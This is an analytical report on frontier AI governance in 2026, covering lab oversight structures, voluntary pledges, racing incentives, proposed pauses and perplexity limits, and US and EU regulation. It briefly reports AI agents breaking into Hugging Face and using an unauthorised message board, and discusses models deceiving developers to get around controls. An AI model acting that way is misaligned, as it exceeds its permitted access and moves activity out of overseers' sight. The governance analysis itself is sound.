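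Google reorganised much of this in August and September 2026, and it is unclear whether both of Google DeepMind's councils have kept their roles. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis told staff on 5 August that Hassabis would give up the daily running of Google DeepMind to concentrate on "the big picture". Koray Kavukcuoglu took over both frontier research and the Gemini app, which has more than 950 million monthly users, so he now has to weigh long-term risk against the product's needs. Hassabis has more time for long-term risk but only advises on models.

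Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that the lab was losing some of its independence from the rest of Google (*How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). Some staff also feared that the transfer of the lab's risk assessors to the public policy unit would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that the team might lose access it needs.

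A separate long-term council can spend a whole meeting on a danger three years away, whereas a launch committee will nearly always deal with the next launch first. But a launch committee can ignore a council that only advises, and neither body may act on a finding that concerns both. A single chain of review that does both jobs avoids these problems, but its members may have no time to look ahead.

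It is probably better to assign forecasting to a separate group with no launch duties, but still use its forecasts in launch decisions. The group would write its conclusions into the register as gates, and the people who approve launches would have to apply those gates or explain in writing why they had not. There is little evidence on which structure works best. OpenAI's single chain did not prevent the July breach, and the public knows too little about what Google's councils have advised to judge them by results.

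### Dividing staff and computing power

Foresight also needs people and computing power that managers can't divert to the next launch. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike was describing a dispute he had lost, but his account suggests that such a promise does little for a team that has to ask for its share each time.

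Percentages can also mislead. OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to the computing costs of only the activity it monitors, so the figure isn't comparable to the 20% in the 2023 promise. Spending on monitoring today's models also doesn't fund research on future ones. A company that gives a percentage should therefore state what it is a share of and which work it includes.

A guaranteed minimum for each kind of work would be more reliable. For example, a company with 100 safety staff could keep at least 30 on risks that its products do not yet pose and at least 40 on current products. The other 30 could go wherever an alert or a wave of complaints required them. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the best split. Most importantly, managers should need the board committee's consent to go below either minimum, because they will be most tempted to do so just before a big launch.

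The company can divide its computing power in the same way and decide in advance which work gets priority in a shortage. OpenAI's choice to move safety and alignment work first in August is a good precedent. Otherwise, the security measures could have delayed the research needed to make Astra safe.

### Do future catastrophes crowd out present harms?

Some researchers think that focusing on future catastrophes draws attention away from people AI is already harming. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, partly because of the risk of losing control of civilisation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that it was dangerous to be distracted by a fantasy of AI utopia or apocalypse. They wanted to focus on exploited workers,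 data taken without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, took the opposite view that May. His organisation had just published a statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He argued that societies can manage several risks at once and that ignoring either present or future harms would be reckless. A year later, Leike went further and complained that present products were crowding out work on future dangers.

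Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the dispute in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Across three experiments, a total of 10,800 people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It doesn't settle whether companies can address both, because worrying about a second risk takes little effort, while a safety team's time is limited.

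The evidence from inside companies is mixed. The frameworks do not cover emotional dependence, and OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update without a required test for flattery. Both facts support Gebru and her co-authors. The Hugging Face breach fits Leike's complaint better, because OpenAI had not applied its product safeguards to its research. Neither the update nor the breach proves that attention to one risk caused the neglect of the other.

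A company can sometimes improve its long-term foresight and its product review at the same time. OpenAI reports that Astra, which has the most dangerous hacking ability of any OpenAI model so far, also did better than its predecessor in all six categories of the company's tests for teenage users, including emotional reliance and eating disorders. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they can't show what its staff would have done for teenagers if they had not been busy with the risk of cyberattacks.

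Companies could provide better evidence by publishing each year how many people and how much computing power they devote to current products and to future risks. If a company doubled its work on biological weapons risks while its teen-safety team shrank, the critics would have a strong case. If both grew, the critics would have to argue that the teen-safety team should have grown faster.

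## Do voluntary commitments hold under commercial pressure?

Launch gates, audits and pauses take time, so a company may commit to them sincerely and still find the commitment too expensive to keep. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

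### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth 10. They split it equally if they move at the same speed, but if only one slows down, the faster company takes 8 and the slower one 2. Racing also makes an accident more likely, which would hurt both through lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. Say the expected cost to each company is nothing if both slow down, 2 if one races and 4 if both race. With these invented numbers, the companies earn the following:

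| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 6 |
| **A races** | A 6, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Each company earns 5 if both slow down and 1 if both race, so both want a general slowdown. But if B slows down, A earns 6 by racing instead of 5, and if B races, A earns 1 by racing instead of 0. The same is true for B. Both therefore race and earn 1, even if they promised to slow down, because a promise doesn't change these payoffs.

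Verification can help if the game is repeated enough times. Suppose it lasts eight quarters, and each company slows down until it catches the other racing, then races from then on. If neither cheats, each earns 40 in total. A company that cheats by racing from the start earns 6 in the first quarter and, if its rival notices at once, 1 in each of the other seven, for a total of 13. It earns more than 40 only if its rival fails to notice for at least seven of the eight quarters.

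The threat of punishment weakens near the end of the competition, when there is little opportunity left to punish anyone. It also fails if a company thinks a short lead would let it win permanently, for example because its AI could then build better AI faster than rivals could catch up. A company that fears runaway self-improvement therefore has reason to want restraint, but also to doubt that a rival will keep to it.

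Customers, staff or insurers could change companies' incentives by rewarding care. If they make slowing down worth an extra 2, a company whose rival slows down earns 7 by slowing down too and 6 by racing. If its rival races, it earns 2 by slowing down and 1 by racing. Slowing down is better in both cases, as it would be with any reward above 1. But if the faster company could take the whole market, the reward would have to be above 3. The people offering it would still need a way to tell who had really slowed down.

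The game also assumes that the companies pay for accidents. If all the harm fell on other people, A and B would earn 5 each whether they both slowed down or both raced. They would then have no commercial reason to want an agreement, even if the public needed one.

Amodei thinks the rewards for care are already strong. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Other developers then become much more interested in the practice, he writes, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He gives no figures, but this is plausible because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. This pressure probably works best for practices that job candidates can see, such as a safety framework, since they can't tell whether a company started a training run a month too soon.

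### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Enough time has passed to judge companies' early promises to governments. In July 2023, seven developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing before release and protection for model weights. Nine more companies signed later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. A company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero, so this result mainly shows that outsiders had no means of checking. The scores also cannot show what the pledges achieved, since companies may have promised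 things they were already doing.

The Seoul pledge of May 2024 is easier to judge because it had a deadline. The signatories were to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Ten months later, twelve of the twenty had done so. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished it in August. Low grades from Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks were also thin.

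Product launches can also make these promises harder to keep. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its first safety document on the model some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

A company can also rewrite a promise before the time comes to keep it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, a series of increasingly strict safeguards, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company had by then defined the abilities that would call for the fourth level, but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023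 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had published that revision, but someone relying on the 2023 promise would have had to compare the versions to discover that it had been removed.

### Anthropic's removed pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep acceptable. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that policies like its own would lead to binding rules for everyone, but three years later Congress had not passed any.

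Anthropic's argument is sound in the two-company game, where a company that slows down alone earns nothing and reduces the expected harm from an accident without eliminating it. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge despite already having rivals. The main difference in 2026 was that its models were much closer to the point where keeping the pledge might hurt its business, which is also when a promise to stop matters most.

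Nathan Calvin listed the change among his reasons to doubt Anthropic, and Amodei replied by listing costly choices the company had made. According to thezvi, these included delaying the release of the Mythos model, supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a great deal, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

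Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, just after it had given up the pledge. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later estimated that the wait had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". So a company can hold back a model without having promised to. But rivals can't plan around restraint they had no reason to expect, and they may not learn what the company gave up until months later.

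### The six-week delay

Anthropic showed restraint again on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

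According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The real loss may be smaller, because researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods so that the run produces a better model when it starts, and the company can use the idle chips to refine existing models.

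Anthropic had probably already disclosed this delay. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company reported that it had put off pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* adds that the company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic presented the delay as a risk before the listing and as leadership afterwards.

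The newsletter's stronger objection is that outsiders can't check the delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day the run begins, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The prospectus is still fairly good evidence that Anthropic postponed something because, as Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement to investors carries legal risk. It is much weaker evidence of how long the run would have been delayed anyway, for instance while Anthropic waited for chips or data.

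An evaluator inside the company could settle most of this. She would need the training schedule from before the decision, records of what each large group of chips was doing in November and December, and a written list of the conditions for starting. She could then report, without revealing anything about the model's design, whether the company had met those conditions.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this doesn't establish that investors were rewarding caution. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to some of them that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever Amodei wrote. If investors did reward caution this much, developers' incentives would change, but it would take several announcements on more ordinary days to show what investors think of a delay.

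Anthropic could also afford to wait. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which concludes from the prospectus that the company would not slow frontier development on its own. The six-week delay is a small exception, as is the 14-day limit on using new models for research. A developer with less money and impatient lenders would find such a delay much harder.

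### Proposals to slow down together

Developers have discussed joint limits for years. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading projects could agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to cap how much AI capability grows each year, but no such agreement followed.

Anthropic revived the idea in June 2026, when it wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, its conditions were that all the leading developers take part and that each have a credible way to show it had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think the call was genuine and suspected that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Tech Trenches called the proposal a pledge that Anthropic would never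 have to keep, because some rival would always refuse to take part.

A conditional promise is still the kind that can work in a repeated game, because "I will slow down while you do" is the strategy that earned both companies 40. The critics are right that a company gives up nothing by making such a promise as long as nobody can check the condition. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI took a different position that week, arguing that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", should determine the rules.

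In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that they included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other co-founders and OpenAI's Saachi Jain, and that Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

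Critics accused the signatories of virtue signalling, naivety about China and trying to shape regulation in their companies' favour. They also asked why an industry would want Washington to stop work it could stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). At least part of the answer is that each company can stop only its own work. The criticism is fairer for an executive who signed than for an engineer, because an executive can let outsiders verify what his company does without waiting for anyone else.

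In September, Amodei (2026) set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that begins with embedded evaluators, who would make any later promise verifiable. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act or deceive well enough for researchers to learn much from them. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

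### Perplexity as a common limit

Companies that agree to a limit need a way to measure it. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that really came next, then:

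log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural log of the probabilities a model gives the right tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model gives the right token a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

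OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete goal in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading models' written reasoning.

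One advantage of a perplexity limit is that it doesn't require guessing which dangerous skill will appear next. Developers can also predict perplexity fairly well before a large training run and track it during the run, so a company could stop at the limit instead of discovering afterwards that the model had passed it.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a common measure, however, most importantly that it covers only pre-training. OpenAI admits that step-by-step reasoning has greatly increased what models can do without lowering their perplexity. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although almost three years of progress separate them. A company held to a perplexity limit could therefore spend on later stages of training and keep making its models more dangerous.

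Perplexity scores from different companies are not directly comparable, a point Microsoft's head of AI also made, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The scores depend on the test text, on what the model saw in training and on how the developer divides text into tokens. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, as Infocom points out. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement could mean a large gain in ability.

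A neutral organisation could solve part of the comparison problem by testing every company's models on a secret collection of new text and scoring them per character instead of per token. This would not help measure progress after pre-training, which is presumably why Pachocki would use perplexity alongside other measurements.

The proposal still had no first limit or date when do Rosario (2026) reported it in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added detail on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes evolving limits on how smart AI may become relative to people. It also proposes that developers prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The company complained that it was making major safety decisions, such as its September pause, without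 knowing whether other developers applied similar standards. By publishing its perplexity figures, OpenAI gave rivals some of the same kind of information it wants from them, although they can't check it.

### The standards body and antitrust law

A standards body could set such limits and run the tests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch one by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is reportedly modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' organisation, but a federal agency supervises FINRA. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, whereas a developer could leave a voluntary body or never join.

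Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors to produce less or hold back products. Companies can usually agree on how to test for a danger, but an agreement to delay their next models by three months looks much more like a cartel, even if the real reason is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous to allow.

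Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could pass an exemption, or an agency could set the limit, so that the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Until then, the legally safest steps are those a company takes alone, such as Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's publication of its figures, but in the game a company that acts alone loses out to its rivals.

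### What nuclear power and chemicals suggest

Two older American industries tried to regulate themselves after a disaster, with different results. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), took his title from the operators' belief that another bad accident anywhere could put them all out of business.

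Embarrassment and insurance premiums were not always enough to make a plant improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior managers were to blame, and the top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had acted.

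American nuclear plants became more reliable after INPO began its work, but the regulator tightened its rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Peer reviewers can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid, damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed in time.

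Chemical manufacturers started Responsible Care in the United States in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and dealings with the public. In the early years, members did not have to undergo outside inspections, and their trade association did not expel companies that fell short.

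Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the pollution figures that plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members, but because pollution was falling across the industry, a member could still truthfully announce progress.

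The study doesn't prove that joining made companies worse, because dirtier companies were more likely to join. It also measured pollution, not accidents. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that Responsible Care plants polluted more than comparable plants but had fewer accidents, possibly because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. That would fit the version of the game in which companies have no reason to prevent harm to strangers.

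| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Teams from INPO and other operators | Nobody from outside, as a rule | Evaluators at some companies, on terms each company negotiates |
| Power behind the rules | A regulator that can shut a plant | None for the programme's own codes | None for the planned standards body |
| Price of a bad result | Higher premiums and loss of face among peers | Very little | Bad publicity, if the result becomes public |
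| Who pays for one member's disaster | All reactor operators contribute by law | Mainly the company responsible | Mainly the company responsible, if a court holds it liable |
| Competition between members | Weak, since most sold power in their own areas | Strong | Very strong |

Inspection and a regulator with the power to close a plant probably explain most of the difference, although two industries are too few to separate the causes. AI developers have begun to accept inspection. They can hardly inspect one another as nuclear operators do, because a Google engineer inspecting OpenAI would soon learn its most valuable secrets, so they need outsiders such as METR.

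The American government has shown that it can stop an AI release. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But the magazine describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. A standards body could not rely on such decisions to enforce its inspectors' findings, because neither the inspectors nor the companies would know which findings would lead to a ban.

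Developers share some of the nuclear operators' fear of one another's accidents. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it. There are also so few developers that each would notice if one stayed out of an agreement. But nuclear operators could share safety lessons without losing customers, while an AI developer that explains how it fixed a training problem may help a rival build a better model. Nuclear operators also need a licence to run a reactor, even if they ignore their peers. A developer could leave the planned standards body and start its next training run the same day, because it needs no such licence.

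## Which tasks belong to the company and which to the state?

A legislature can bind a developer that wants to leave a voluntary standards body, but it has to decide how much of the work to give the company. If officials write every technical rule, the rules may be out of date within months. They can instead let the company write its own rules and have the state enforce them, as governments have done in food processing and aviation.

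### Three ways to put law behind a company's own rules

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed "enforced self-regulation" in 1982. Each company would write rules that fitted its own operations and submit them to a government agency, which could send them back if they were too weak. A compliance unit inside the company would carry out most inspections. If managers overruled the unit, the unit's director would have to tell the agency. The agency would audit the unit, and courts could punish the company for breaking its own approved rules.

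At OpenAI, this would mean that an agency would approve the safety framework and be told whenever Sam Altman launched a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Approving a separate rulebook for every firm would overwhelm an agency in most industries, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. The harder problem is that companies have reason to propose rules they can easily keep, and the agency needs enough expertise to notice when they do.

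Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposes that officials start with persuasion and, if a company doesn't cooperate, move up to warnings, fines, criminal charges and finally the loss of its licence. A company that cooperates keeps more freedom to regulate itself. Officials should rarely need the harshest penalties, but persuasion works better when the company knows they are available. The United States does not license AI developers, so officials there cannot threaten to revoke a licence.

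In 2003, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described management-based regulation, which requires a company to study its own hazards, write a plan and follow it. A conventional rule might instead require a factory to fit a particular filter or limit its emissions. They thought the management-based approach worked best when companies differ too much for a single technical rule and officials can't easily measure the results. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. But officials who can't measure results will also struggle to tell whether a well-written plan would work.

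| Theory | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced self-regulation | The company, with an agency's approval | A compliance unit in the company, which the agency audits | The state, for breaches of the company's own rules |
| Responsive regulation | The company while it cooperates, the state if it doesn't | The company and the agency, with public-interest groups watching both | The agency, with penalties that grow harsher |
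| Management-based regulation | The state requires a plan and the company writes it | The company, and officials or outside auditors | The state, for a missing, inadequate or ignored plan |

There is some evidence that compulsory planning changes what companies do. A 2007 study by Lori Bennear compared American factories in states with and without laws requiring them to plan how to cut pollution. Factories covered by these laws reduced their toxic releases more, but the benefit seemed to fade after about six years. The factories may have run out of cheap improvements, or planning may have become routine. Either way, a state that passes such a law has to keep checking whether it works.

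### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. In 2019 it told Congress that doing all of this work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. American aviation has long used delegation, and flying became very safe under it.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input, relying on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail's stabilizer in each movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA had by then delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. When MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic.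 Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test.

Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA still depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived possible undue pressure. In 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by giving the FAA more control over who could act for it and forbidding managers to interfere with these employees.

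The state need not do every test itself. The FAA could not have hired 10,000 engineers quickly, and Boeing's pilot did find the danger. But the requirement to pass such findings on failed, and the FAA was unable to recognise which decisions it should have kept. AI regulators would start from a weaker position because they lack the decades of engineering standards that the FAA had. If they rely on a developer's assessment, they should at least require the developer to report any later change to the facts it was based on, such as new tools for the model or a failed test of its sandbox.

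### What the law now asks of developers

The European Union has the strongest law in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to the model, order changes, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

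Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter includes much of what the companies' own frameworks lack. A developer that follows it must assign responsibility for overseeing risk at board level, managing it day to day and checking that the controls work. It must give the people responsible enough money and staff, and send the Commission's AI Office its framework and a report on each model. But the developer still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

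In the United States, state governments have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law lets California punish a company for ignoring its published framework, but not for writing a weak one, because officials don't have to approve the contents.

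New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

| Law | What the company must do | Who can check or punish | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | The Commission, which can also restrict or withdraw a model | In force; enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
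| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report critical incidents and risks from internal use, protect whistleblowers | The attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety information and report incidents | The state, with a new office in its Department of Financial Services | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
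| Illinois SB 315 | Have an independent auditor check its safeguards every year | Auditors and the state | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Publish model information, plan for severe risks, report incidents, accept outside review | Licensed verification organisations and federal officials | A bill that Congress has not passed |

California also has new laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Two bills had proposed ways to do this. In their 2025 versions, AB 1405 would have had auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them, while SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify developers. SB 813 originally offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. This would have given companies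 a reason to seek certification, but it would also have left injured people depending on the certifier's judgement.

The laws deal poorly with models that aren't for sale. The EU Act excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. This exclusion probably applies to the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach. SB 53 covers internal use, but defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. Otherwise, the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' use of an unauthorised message board in May probably would not have qualified, although a report about it would have been very useful.

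The federal bill keeps changing. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that required audits every six months and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July, they separately introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports with national ones. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a version that would keep stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards.

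Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They add that Trahan may go ahead without him, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

### The White House Accord

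The federal government has meanwhile relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, and that keep them from breaking into other systems.
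2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The plan resembles the three lines model that banks use, with a board committee on top. National Law Review points out that the plan creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge. It also doesn't define "independent", specify what auditors should test, or require anyone to publish the results.

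The signatories wrote that they were committed to the measures whether or not the law required them, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They also accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law "over time".

On 3 December, officials met the companies and announced a timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. Each will also "aim" to have its independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters.

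The dates are an improvement because outsiders can check them. In January they can check whether Meta has hired an auditor, but they had no way to determine in October whether its controls were "robust". However, the companies will write the minimum standards themselves, and the weakest wording applies to the committees, which are the only layer with real authority over managers.

### Could the FTC enforce a voluntary promise?

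The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can't enforce the Accord itself because it isn't law. But the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by falsely claiming to follow a voluntary code. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over its tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser. One of the FTC's charges was that Google had falsely claimed to follow the advertising industry's code of conduct.

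The FTC would have to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. A false claim to have hired an independent auditor might qualify. The case would be much weaker if the company openly admitted missing the deadline, because a broken promise is deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it or continued to claim that it had kept it. A company could also leave the Accord and say so.

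Even a successful case might not cost a developer much. The FTC could fine Google because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. For a first deception of this kind, the agency can usually obtain only an order, and can seek fines if the company later breaks it.

It is also unclear whether the FTC would want to bring such a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the president's new Super Intelligence Force, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In July the FTC also proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's reply that the agency has no authority to override state law.

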